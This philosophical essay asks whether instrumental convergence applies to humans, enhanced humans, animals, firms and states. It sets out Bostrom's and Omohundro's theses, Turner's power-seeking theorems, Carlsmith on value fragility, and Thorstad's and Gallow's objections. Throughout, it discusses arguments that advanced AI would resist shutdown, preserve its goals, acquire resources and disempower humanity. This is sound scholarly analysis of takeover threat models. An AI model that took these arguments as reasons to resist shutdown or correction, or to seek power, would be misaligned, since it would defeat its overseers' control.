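# Does instrumental convergence apply to humans, enhanced humans and other non-AI agents?

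## What instrumental convergence claims and whom it might cover

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals will share certain instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal. The claim developed in writing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where people use it to argue that a machine with almost any purpose would have reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. Its usual wording doesn't restrict it to machines, so it might also hold for people, people with artificially raised intelligence, animals, firms and states.

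A 25-year-old woman might save a tenth of her salary every month without yet knowing what she will spend it on. She can wait to decide because money would help whether she buys a house, travels for a year or cares for a sick parent. Somebody who knew nothing of her deeper wishes could still have guessed that she would save. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the If Anyone Builds It site, makes the same point about drivers, almost all of whom have to stop for fuel wherever they are going.

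### Bostrom's thesis and Omohundro's drives

The standard wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He says there are several instrumental values whose "attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The agents must be intelligent enough to see what would help them, and he expects more intelligent agents to see it more often. He therefore concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence far better than any human at reasoning from ends to means. He discusses humans mainly to show where the thesis needs qualifying.

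Bostrom lists five convergent means. One is self-preservation, since an agent with goals for the future can usually do more to achieve them if it survives. This reason is hard to isolate in people, who also seem to value survival for its own sake. Another is keeping one's final goals, since an agent that stops wanting something will stop working for it. This describes people poorly. Bostrom remarks that they often let their values drift, and that someone who does not currently care much for children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* and deny that instrumental rationality requires any agent to preserve its goals.

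The other three means are cognitive improvement, better technology and resources, and the human cases are mixed here too. Clearer thinking helps with most plans, but it takes time and effort, and a person with reliable experts to call on may not need it. Some animals even give up cognitive capacity: the sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently and digests part of its own brain. For technology, Bostrom's example is the Luddite handloom weavers, who may have had sound reasons to oppose a more efficient loom. People go on acquiring resources far beyond their biological needs, and he attributes much of this to the pursuit of status, mates, friends and influence. But nearly all humans have lacked easy ways of acquiring more or faced rivals of similar strength, and Bostrom allows that acquiring more may not be worthwhile for such agents.

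Bostrom credits the underlying idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. His counterexample is filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. A search for convergent instrumental goals in human life should therefore include routine chores as well as ambitious pursuits.

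Omohundro's account implies that people and animals are under the same kind of pressure as machines to pursue their goals consistently, but less of it. In a talk of March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described how agents with inconsistent preferences lose out in competition. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy travelling in circles, and rivals can take advantage of this. Markets and natural selection therefore push agents towards consistent pursuit of their goals. But they correct only the weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting, whereas a self-improving machine could look for all of its weaknesses in advance.

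### Three claims in one thesis

Bostrom's wording mixes a claim about what would be useful with a claim about what agents will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates the two and adds a third, which he thinks the argument for AI catastrophe needs.

| Thorstad's name | The claim | A human example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Certain means would help most agents to reach their goals | A large inheritance would be useful to almost anyone |
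| Goal Pursuit | Most intelligent agents would in fact pursue those means | People work for monthly pay and save some of it |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would pursue those means far enough, if successful, to disempower humanity for good | Someone sets out to gain permanent control over everyone else |

Examples of Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit are common in everyday life, but for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit one has to imagine a fanatic. Thorstad thinks that very few people seek total and permanent control over humanity, partly because they fear failure but also because most people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing. His definition includes the words "if successful" because the claim concerns what agents try to get, so a would-be world ruler with no army or followers still counts.

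Evidence for Goal Realization does little to establish Goal Pursuit, because it leaves out what the agent would have to give up. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail anyway. He also warns that "has an incentive to" can mean either that an agent would benefit from having something or that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it. In conversation, people slip from the first claim to the second, which is harder to establish.

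An agent may also forgo something useful because it has other goals that weigh against getting it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. Money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to rob banks and no other goal to weigh against the robbery. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money too, but says that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

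*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point more precisely, arguing that even if self-preservation serves one of an agent's goals, it doesn't follow that it serves the agent's goals taken together. That depends on what else the agent wants and how strongly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a related objection, that accounts of convergence tend to assume a single overriding goal, which evolved agents such as humans don't have. I would not rely on this too heavily as proof of human restraint, since someone with many goals may find that money serves all of them.

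The step from Goal Pursuit to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a matter of degree. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne illustrate it with states. A state may seek power and still not obliterate its competitors, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Proof that people save, study and seek promotion would support Goal Pursuit but do little to support the catastrophic claim. Likewise, the fact that few people seek to rule the world counts against the catastrophic claim for humans, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to money.

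### What "power" means

The list of five means does not include power, in the sense of the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that the concept plays little explicit role in Bostrom's paper or Omohundro's, and that later researchers emphasized it. Power is an umbrella term here, because staying alive, holding resources and thinking well all add to what an agent can do.

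The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that instrumental convergence is most fundamentally a claim about ability, and one person can gain ability without others losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while her patients gain years in which to pursue their own plans. Power over others is narrower than ability in general. It is the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not, and it does not always harm them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good.

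An agent that wants power as ability may also come to want power as control, because other people's labour is useful and other people can get in the way. It need not use force. Nations sometimes go to war for what another nation produces and sometimes trade for it. Bales points out that trade can be the better choice even on selfish grounds, because war is costly and the aggressor may lose.

A loose definition of power can also make the thesis true but empty. If power just means an ability to pursue one's ends that has no downsides, then it is useful. But Gallow observes that birthday candles with no downsides are useful in the same sense, and nobody predicts that robots will carry them. Some definitions, including the one used in the best-known power-seeking theorems, measure power by the number of options open to an agent. This gives the thesis more content, but power in this sense is less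 obviously good to have. Comparing many options takes time, and a person with many more options than the neighbours may attract resentment.

People can also want power for its own sake. If one politician seeks office to pass a particular law and another because he enjoys being obeyed, only the first is a case of instrumental convergence, although the two may behave alike for decades. Their behavior differs once power stops being useful, just as a saver who has bought her house and provided for her old age can ease off, while a miser keeps hoarding. Ambitious people are therefore weaker evidence for the thesis than they seem, unless something shows what they want the power for.

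### The agents in question

An enhanced human is a person whose cognitive ability technology has increased, before or after birth. Strong enhancement means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points.

| Kind of agent | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | Human beings without such enhancement |
| People enhanced by embryo selection | Parents using in vitro fertilisation chose the embryo whose genes predicted higher cognitive ability |
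| People enhanced by gene editing | Someone altered their DNA to raise their cognitive ability |
| People enhanced by brain implants | A device connected to the brain adds to what they can remember or work out |
| Whole brain emulations | Computer simulations of particular brains, detailed enough to think and act as those people would |
| Animals | Non-human creatures that act on goals, with or without long-range planning |
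| Firms | Organisations that produce or trade, usually for profit |
| States | Political organisations that govern a territory and its population |

Firms and states are agents in a looser sense than people, since their members have their own goals. Omohundro remarked that a collective agent often behaves irrationally as a whole because some of its parts are each rationally pursuing their own ends.

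We also know much more about what humans want than about what an unknown machine wants, which affects how the thesis applies to them. Tarsney defines a means as convergent if an agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. The randomness represents ignorance about what the agent wants. Bostrom describes human minds as a small and fairly tight cluster in the space of possible minds, and he expects that a brain emulation might inherit the motives of the person it copies, unless the copying or later enhancement corrupts them. A means that serves most conceivable goals could therefore serve human goals badly, and people could agree on means, such as a good reputation, that would be worthless to a solitary machine.

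Whether the thesis covers these agents depends on four questions. Do people, animals, firms and states seek power as a means, and if so, how much? Does greater intelligence strengthen the tendency, or mostly make agents better at getting what they already wanted? When people and trained AI systems face conditions unlike those in which they learned their goals, which goals do they keep? If an enhanced person and an AI system both sought power, would the danger be the same?

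## The view that it covers every capable agent

The argument for applying instrumental convergence to people is that the thesis assumes little about an agent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which both brains and computers can have. The agent also needs a future goal and some actions that affect whether it reaches that goal. A bishop raising money for a cathedral meets these conditions, and so does a trading program. On this view, AI gets most of the attention only because it may become far more capable than any person. Someone who became equally capable would have the same reasons to gather resources and to keep others from interfering.

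*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many simplified environments most goals give an agent reason to stay alive and keep its options open, whatever its instincts. This was a response to sceptics, who often say that people who fear power-seeking machines are projecting human instincts onto them. The paper also cites parallels outside computing, such as turnpike theory in economics, which studies how certain paths of accumulation tend to be best. The proof depends on which outcomes each action leaves within reach, so it would apply to a politician with an inherited appetite for status as well as to a machine without one, provided that the politician's situation fits the model.

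### How the theorem works

The model is a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function, R, gives each state a number for how much the agent values spending one step there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth as much as an immediate one. When γ is close to 1, the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

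Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as follows:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Power is how well an agent could do from state s, averaged over the goals it might have. V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it always chose the best action for its goal. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probability. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a reward per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

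Suppose, for example, that the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that can only stay in its current state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can stay permanently in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

"Most reward functions" has a special meaning in the theorem. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) use an example from the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Take any three values, say 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them to the three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of the six, and in the other four Pac-Man does better by surviving. "Most" means that in every such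 set of reassignments, at least as many favour the side with more outcomes as favour the other side. Nobody has counted the goals that real agents have, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some reassignments may be more likely in practice than others.

The theorem has a strict and a broad version. In the strict version, going right must offer a counterpart to everything the agent could do by going left. Going right then gives at least as much power under most reassignments, and is the best choice at least as often as going left, however heavily the agent discounts the future. Few real situations are that symmetrical. The broad version compares only the conditions in which an agent could end up permanently. Many more environments satisfy it, but it assumes an agent that doesn't discount the future at all. Death and shutdown are each a single permanent condition, whereas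 a surviving agent can usually choose among many, so most reward functions favour avoiding death and shutdown.

Even in this model, seeking power is sometimes a waste of time. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, yet the second route is twice as likely to be the best choice because the more powerful position is a detour for most goals. Similarly, someone who already knows she wants to be a nurse may have little use for a general science degree, even though it would also let her become a chemist.

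### Agents who choose imperfectly

These results apply to agents who always make the best choice, which no human does. Turner and Tadepalli replaced perfect choice with a weaker condition called retargetability. A way of choosing is retargetable towards a larger set of outcomes if, whenever it leads to the smaller set, the agent's values can be rearranged so that it leads to the larger set instead. Suppose that each arrangement of values leading to the smaller set has n counterparts leading to the larger one, and no two arrangements share a counterpart. Then at least n times as many arrangements lead to the larger set as to the smaller one, so the larger set accounts for at least n/(n+1) of the arrangements that lead to either.

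Many imperfect ways of choosing meet this condition. The table gives the results for Pac-Man with the values 10, 5 and 0.

| How the agent chooses | Assignments favouring survival | Even odds | Assignments favouring death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Usually a better outcome, with occasional mistakes | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
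| Always the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The agents in the second and third rows are much like people, who make mistakes and often settle for what is good enough. But the fourth row shows that the result has little to do with intelligence. An agent that always picks what it values least shows the same tendency as a perfect planner, because survival offers two outcomes and death only one. Someone who chose a final outcome by rolling a die would show it too. The extension easily covers humans, but it does so by counting outcomes. It doesn't establish that anyone recognizes that power would be useful and pursues it.

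An agent is not retargetable if it makes the same choice whatever its values are. A person who would keep a promise no matter what she stood to gain by breaking it resembles such an agent in that one respect, but people otherwise seem easy to retarget. When Turner and Tadepalli speculate about trained AI systems, they compare them to people. They write that altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably reinforce different activities and so change the person's priorities.

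They also link retargetability to ability, using the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. A learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no change to its rewards can teach it to leave. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores far better, and they expect that suitable rewards could direct it to almost any part of the level. They speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable. If the same holds for people, someone who doesn't know how to win an election won't enter politics successfully even if her desires come to require it, but a more capable person with the same desires might.

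### Checking the assumptions against a human being

The agent in the model has one reward function forever, while people's goals change over a lifetime. This difference matters less than it may seem, because a person who expects to want something different in twenty years has an extra reason to keep her options open. The formula's average over possible goals then describes the goals she might have in the future.

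A more serious mismatch is that the rewards depend on where the agent is, not how it got there. Most people care whether they earned their money or stole it. Turner and Tadepalli's version allows an outcome to be a whole course of events, so "rich through theft" and "rich through work" can count as separate outcomes. But counting reassignments then gives goals that favour theft the same weight as those that favour work, and human upbringing doesn't produce the two equally often. Thorstad objects more generally that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

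Another problem is that the original formula assumes an agent can find the best policy, which requires knowing exactly where each action leads. Turner and colleagues point out that, by this formula, everyone has the power to win the lottery, because anyone could pick the winning ticket. They therefore offer a second definition, in which an agent's power depends on the best policy it knows about. Their example has five possible final outcomes. An agent that acts at random gets an average outcome, one that has learned to reach three of the five can have the best of those three, and one that understands the whole environment can have the best of all five. If the outcomes' values are again random numbers between 0 and 1, power rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.83.

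In this example, learning gives the agent two-thirds more power without any new resources. It also changes which way the agent should go. The partly informed agent has more power if it goes left, because it knows how to reach both outcomes there but only one on the right. Once fully informed, it gains more by going right. An enhanced person might therefore become more powerful without seeking power, and might also see value in positions that her neighbours had sensibly ignored.

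The model also leaves out rivals. Other people could appear in it only as part of the environment, responding to the agent by fixed rules, whereas real people watch one another, form alliances and resist. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents who discount very little will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they did not prove this, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. Rivals could weaken the motive to seek power, since a visible grab for it invites resistance, or strengthen it, since a person with hostile neighbours has more need of defences.

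Finally, the result about avoiding death and shutdown requires an agent that gives the distant future full weight. A person who discounted by 5 percent a year would give an outcome forty years away about an eighth of the weight of an immediate one, and she might not be alive to enjoy it. Discounting doesn't always discourage expansion. Bostrom notes that it reduces the weight of a future acquisition's drawbacks as well as its benefits, so an agent may still plan to expand later. But people usually have to train or campaign for years before they gain power, and then discounting makes power less attractive.

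The model fits people well enough to support its modest conclusion that survival and a wide choice of options would serve most goals they might have. The fit is much worse for the conjecture about accumulating resources at others' expense, which depends on patience and on how rivals respond.

### An illustration with moral costs

A calculation with invented numbers can show how scruples weigh against having more options. Option A leads to one outcome. Option B leads to n outcomes, and a person who takes B can have whichever of them she likes best. The value she places on each outcome is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, and B offers n of them, so B is the better option with probability n/(n+1), the same fraction as in Turner and Tadepalli's result. That probability is 75% when B leads to three outcomes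 and 91% when it leads to ten.

Now suppose that B requires her to betray a colleague, and that she counts the betrayal as a loss of 0.5. She should choose B only if its best outcome is worth at least 0.5 more than A's. The third column of the table shows the probability of this, which is 0.5 − (1 − 0.5^(n+1))/(n+1). The last column keeps the same loss but draws values from an exponential distribution, which has the same average of 0.5 but no upper limit, though very high values are rare.

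| Outcomes behind B | B is better, no moral cost | B is better, cost of 0.5 | B is better, cost of 0.5, values without upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 27% | 43% |
| 10 | 91% | 41% | 75% |
| 100 | 99% | 49% | 97% |

In the third column, B never passes 50%, however many outcomes it offers. No outcome can be worth more than 1, so B is worth at most 0.5 after she subtracts 0.5 for the betrayal, and A is worth more than that half the time. If value has no upper limit, B's best outcome keeps getting better as the number of outcomes grows, and it eventually outweighs any fixed moral penalty.

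Enhancement adds options, because a person who thinks more clearly can find more uses for a position of influence, and this moves her down the table. If her values have an upper limit, a strong scruple will still stop her at least half the time, however clever she becomes. Without that limit, the scruple becomes less likely to stop her with each gain in ability. Even with the limit, a person with a weak scruple, of strength 0.1, would choose B 81% of the time if ten outcomes were available through it, and at most 90% of the time however many there were.

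Two changes to the set-up would make enhancement less worrying. First, the moral penalty might not be fixed. Someone who rules out betrayal won't do it for any prize, and someone who minds large harms more than small ones will face a larger penalty as her plans become more ambitious. Second, enhancement might also improve the honest option, A. If A led to two outcomes and B to six, B would still be better 75% of the time without the moral penalty, but with the penalty and limited values the figure would drop from 27% to 14%. As the number of honest routes grows, the best of them gets close to the highest possible value and wrongdoing can add little, so a gifted inventor may have less to gain from theft than a mediocre one.

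### When people optimise hard for different values

How dangerous a powerful person would be also depends on what she would do with the power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this question in a series of essays, partly in response to the economist Robin Hanson, who had criticised people worried about AI for fearing future machines so much more than future humans. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs their reasoning as resting on two claims. The first is that AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and the second is that AIs are more likely to have values whose pursuit would leave the future almost worthless. Carlsmith reads Hanson as denying both. In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a speaker called Robin argues that human values concerning gender, family, work and religion have already changed greatly and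 will keep changing even without AI.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible but thinks it points to a real difficulty. One of the main arguments for fearing an AI's values is value fragility, the claim that optimising hard for slightly wrong values yields an almost worthless future. Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining human values with a single component removed. Without a dislike of boredom, for instance, the future might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever. Carlsmith asks why the same argument wouldn't apply to other people's values.

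The best formal support he has found for fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a poor guide once people start aiming at it. If two sets of values agree fairly well about ordinary situations, a weak optimiser choosing among those situations will usually produce a result that is acceptable by both. A very powerful optimiser chooses among all possible arrangements of matter, most of which look nothing like ordinary life, and the two sets may not agree about those. The best arrangement by one set would then be no better than a random arrangement by the other, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to anybody.

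Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, since someone would have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites the AI researcher Katja Grace's objection that although a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, image generators trained on faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes a whole component of value, but an agent that has learned values imperfectly may not make that kind of mistake.

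But if the argument does work, it gives no threshold below which a difference in values is safe. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a happy life inside a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, those friends would ruin the future if they controlled it. Carlsmith also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share a track through the city, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes there, but further out they end in different towns. Similarly, utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules can all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they would build very different worlds if each had unlimited power.

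The usual explanations of why an AI's values would go wrong also seem to fit people. Nate Soares expects the first artificial minds to be messy collections of impulses, whose final goals will depend on how they happen to resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith remarks that human minds seem much the same. Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct an agent's false beliefs, but that nothing comparable corrects its values. The same would be true of a person who thinks hard about what she ultimately wants.

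Instrumental convergence adds the premise that people with different values would each have reason to seek control. Together, the premises suggest that no one should trust anyone else with great power. A person shouldn't even trust her own future self, whose values may have changed after she read a moving book or fell in love. Carlsmith does not endorse this conclusion and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He uses it to challenge the premises, since anyone who rejects it must weaken one of them or find some fact about human beings that keeps the conclusion from following.

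### Three replies

Perhaps people would agree if they reflected for long enough, though Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People have similar bodies, genes and ways of learning from one another, so they are more likely to agree with each other than with a machine. But Carlsmith's examples count against expecting easy agreement. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible and would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering and would prefer it empty. Yet both groups have reflected on their values far more than most people, have similar habits of thought and even write for the same blogs. Classical utilitarians might also disagree among themselves about exactly which kind of pleasure to maximise.

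Values might also saturate, meaning that beyond some point more resources would do little or nothing to improve things in a person's own view. In the illustration above, these are the values with an upper limit. Selfish wishes seem especially likely to saturate, since one person can only use so many houses. Carlsmith considers whether people would then give more weight to impartial aims, but says this too is a convenient assumption. He adds that if saturation solves the problem for humans, designers might be able to build it into AI systems as well.

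Fully satisfying only a person's selfish wishes could even make matters worse. The person would then be guided by impartial ideals, and ideals such as the greatest possible happiness have no obvious upper limit. An agent with a limited goal may also keep seeking resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check its count again and again, if it had nothing better to do with them. Most people would have something better to do, so in this case their other interests would protect everyone else as much as the limit on any one goal would.

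The third reply is that many people would do far better than an indifferent machine even if they gained enormous power. Carlsmith himself thinks that "tons of humans" would spare everyone's lives and make the future a good place to live. In his next essay, he describes being nice as partly a matter of giving some weight to what others want just because they want it. Yudkowsky agrees that people can have this trait. In an interview, he asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens, and acknowledged that Fridman was presumably too nice to slaughter them all on his way out. But Yudkowsky attributes such niceness to something particular to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and doesn't expect it to arise in AI by default.

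Carlsmith uses another thought experiment to separate the fear that powerful agents will kill us from the fear that their values will shape the future. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who use their own money mainly to make paperclips. Their neighbours might find the hobby pointless, but a liberal society would tolerate it as it tolerates stamp collecting. A classical utilitarian with unlimited power could be more dangerous than the sect, even though her ideal is recognisably human. In theory, she would have reason to take apart everyone's bodies and use the atoms to produce pleasure more efficiently.

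This is the most convincing of the replies, because it doesn't require people to agree about what is valuable. If a powerful person leaves others alive, free and with their property, they can keep pursuing their own goals, and it matters much less that she would have chosen differently for them. Value fragility is most frightening when one agent decides how to use everything. The reply depends on her still respecting others after she has reflected and gained power, and Carlsmith claims only that many people would behave this way.

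Since nobody can be sure who those people are, Carlsmith suggests treating the problem partly as one of balancing power. Humans have never all shared the same values, and they live together partly because laws, incentives and the strength of others stop any one person from taking over. They therefore don't have to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. A commenter on the essay adds that if every new agent with different values made existing people worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for them. He doubts that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, although his share of power would be larger. The comparison works because the newcomers are about as strong as everyone else and have reasons to trade and cooperate. Carlsmith warns that a balance among much stronger agents would not protect a person who has nothing to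 offer them and whose welfare none of them cares about.

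## The view that human conduct counts against the strong claim

Some philosophers accept that power would help with most goals but deny that agents will therefore pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad notes that he wouldn't rob a bank, however useful the money would be. He admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, but he won't abandon them even for a great gain. The argument for catastrophe requires agents who would set such scruples aside and permanently disempower humanity to gain power.

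Slightly bad values are not enough for that. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would have an unintended goal but would be harmless. Thorstad describes two kinds of flaw that could be serious enough. An agent might care far too little about people losing control of their future, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that loss, which he calls rapid swamping. The nearest human parallels are callousness and fanaticism, and most people are not nearly callous or fanatical enough.

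### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

The power-seeking theorem of Turner and colleagues seems to avoid this problem, since it concerns most possible goals and not just those of decent people. Thorstad replies that its result about avoiding shutdown helps to rebut the claim that we could simply switch off a machine that was trying to take over, but doesn't show that a machine would try to take over. Likewise, nearly everyone would resist being killed or locked up, but that is little evidence of how many people want to rule others.

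Someone might fill the gap by arguing that the best way to keep one's options open is to take everything others could use to restrict them. Thorstad answers that an agent can value its options, as people do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. He adds, following Gallow, that getting rid of people might remove options because there would be fewer agents to interact with. The theorem's definition of power doesn't fill the gap either, since an agent could want that kind of power in order to save the whales.

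Thorstad's next objection changes the environment. In the original, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that are each a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any of these states to any other but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a counterpart to everything the agent could do in either room, and by the theorem's own reasoning most reward functions then favour going there.

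A defender of the theorem could accept this result, but then designers could remove the threat by telling their machines about Dreamland. The defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick, since the states in Dreamland are all much alike and it would value them alike. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this answer. But a defender who gives it can no longer rely on counting states, which was the only reason to think that most agents would avoid shutdown. A prison with ten thousand television channels also offers an enormous number of options, but hardly anyone would give up their freedom for it, because people want to affect things outside the prison. An agent with similar wants would avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, but we can't predict that without knowing something about its goals.

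Thorstad's last objection concerns what we can learn about a particular agent by rearranging its values. His example has eight states: shutdown, the starting point, three states in the left room and three in the right. The agent values them, in that order, at (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1). Shutdown is worth the most, so the agent shuts itself down. If shutdown swaps values with the last state on the right, the list becomes (1,0,0,2,2,0,1,3) and the agent goes right. If it swaps with the first 2 in the left room, the list becomes (2,0,0,3,2,0,1,1) and the agent goes left. Across all rearrangements, the 3 falls on shutdown only one time in eight, but the agent still shuts itself down given the values it actually has.

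The theorem could still serve as a warning if the agent was lucky to have such values, because a small change in its design or training would have given it others. Thorstad answers with an example in which he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. He does not think that different parents, genes and upbringing could easily have led him to value helping at −100 and robbing at 1. He grants that some people may have had those values, but thinks it was not mere luck that he avoided them.

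He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Helping is now the best option in only a quarter of the rearrangements, and with a hundred possible crimes it would be best in about 1 percent. Yet having more crimes to choose from doesn't make anyone more likely to turn criminal.

This is convincing about Thorstad himself, because we know a good deal about how people acquire their values. Upbringing sometimes fails, but the values it produces aren't random. With a new kind of mind, the dispute is about whether the process that forms its values is reliable. Thorstad expects a superintelligence to need much less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. He may be right, but the example of the old lady isn't evidence for that.

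Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also objects to what he calls the wise fool. Power-seeking theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity despite active resistance, yet model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Psychologists often use such models for animals, but the models capture only a small part of human thinking. People can also represent reasons against doing something, and Thorstad sees no reason to assume that a far more intelligent agent couldn't. He says that pointing to an agent's imperfect moral understanding or motivation isn't enough, since his own are imperfect too.

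The same paper discusses an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which divides the universe into regions. An agent adds up how well each region is going by its own standards and moves resources between them. It will strip a region it is indifferent to, or even one it cares about if the resources would achieve more elsewhere. Thorstad says a result of this kind might lead to catastrophe, but through familiar trade-offs between values rather than instrumental convergence.

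The model also shows a weakness in the argument from restraint. In the example from Cappelen and colleagues, a state gives modest weight to foreigners' welfare, but this protects the foreigners only while the state has little to gain from destroying them.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow doesn't rely on human decency. He grants that we know nothing about the desires of a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, and asks what rationality alone would lead her to do. A desire function gives every way the world might turn out a number for how well it satisfies her. Gallow makes three assumptions about these numbers:

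- We have no reason to expect one outcome to satisfy Sia better than another.
- Each number is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as the same distance below it.
- Learning how much she likes some outcomes tells us nothing about how much she likes the rest.

He also includes Sia's own choice in the description of each outcome, so a house bought with wages and the same house bought with stolen money count as two outcomes. From these assumptions he proves that when Sia compares any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. For example, she is as likely to prefer seizing a city's power grid as leaving it alone.

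With three or more acts, the odds can become uneven, and Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. His proof also assumes that the values of the outcomes follow the same normal distribution, or bell curve. An act with one certain outcome gives Sia the full value of that outcome, which may be very high or very low. A gamble's expected value averages the values of several outcomes, so it tends to be middling and is seldom the highest. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by taking the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities. A certain outcome scores 1, a fair coin toss about 0.71 and a gamble among four equally likely outcomes 0.5.

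The bias can be small. In one of his examples, the probabilities that Sia will choose each of three acts are 38, 33 and 29 percent. The bias also doesn't clearly favour the means on Bostrom's list. Sia can't foresee which choices she would make after improving her own mind, so cognitive enhancement seems to leave more to chance, and the bias would count slightly against it. A person deciding whether to have a brain implant is in much the same position.

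Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or accept new desires that will make it choose a. If it keeps them, it can pick the better of two outcomes by its present desires, instead of getting only one. If the values of all three possible outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, the agent should keep its desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* rejects the general principle behind this result, arguing that an agent doesn't fail in its instrumental reasoning just by abandoning a goal.

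The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Imagine that Sia is offered a different prize every day and the game ends when she takes one. Taking today's prize makes sense only if she prefers it to every later one, so with ten equally promising prizes she will wait nine times out of ten. This is close to the result Turner and colleagues obtained by counting outcomes.

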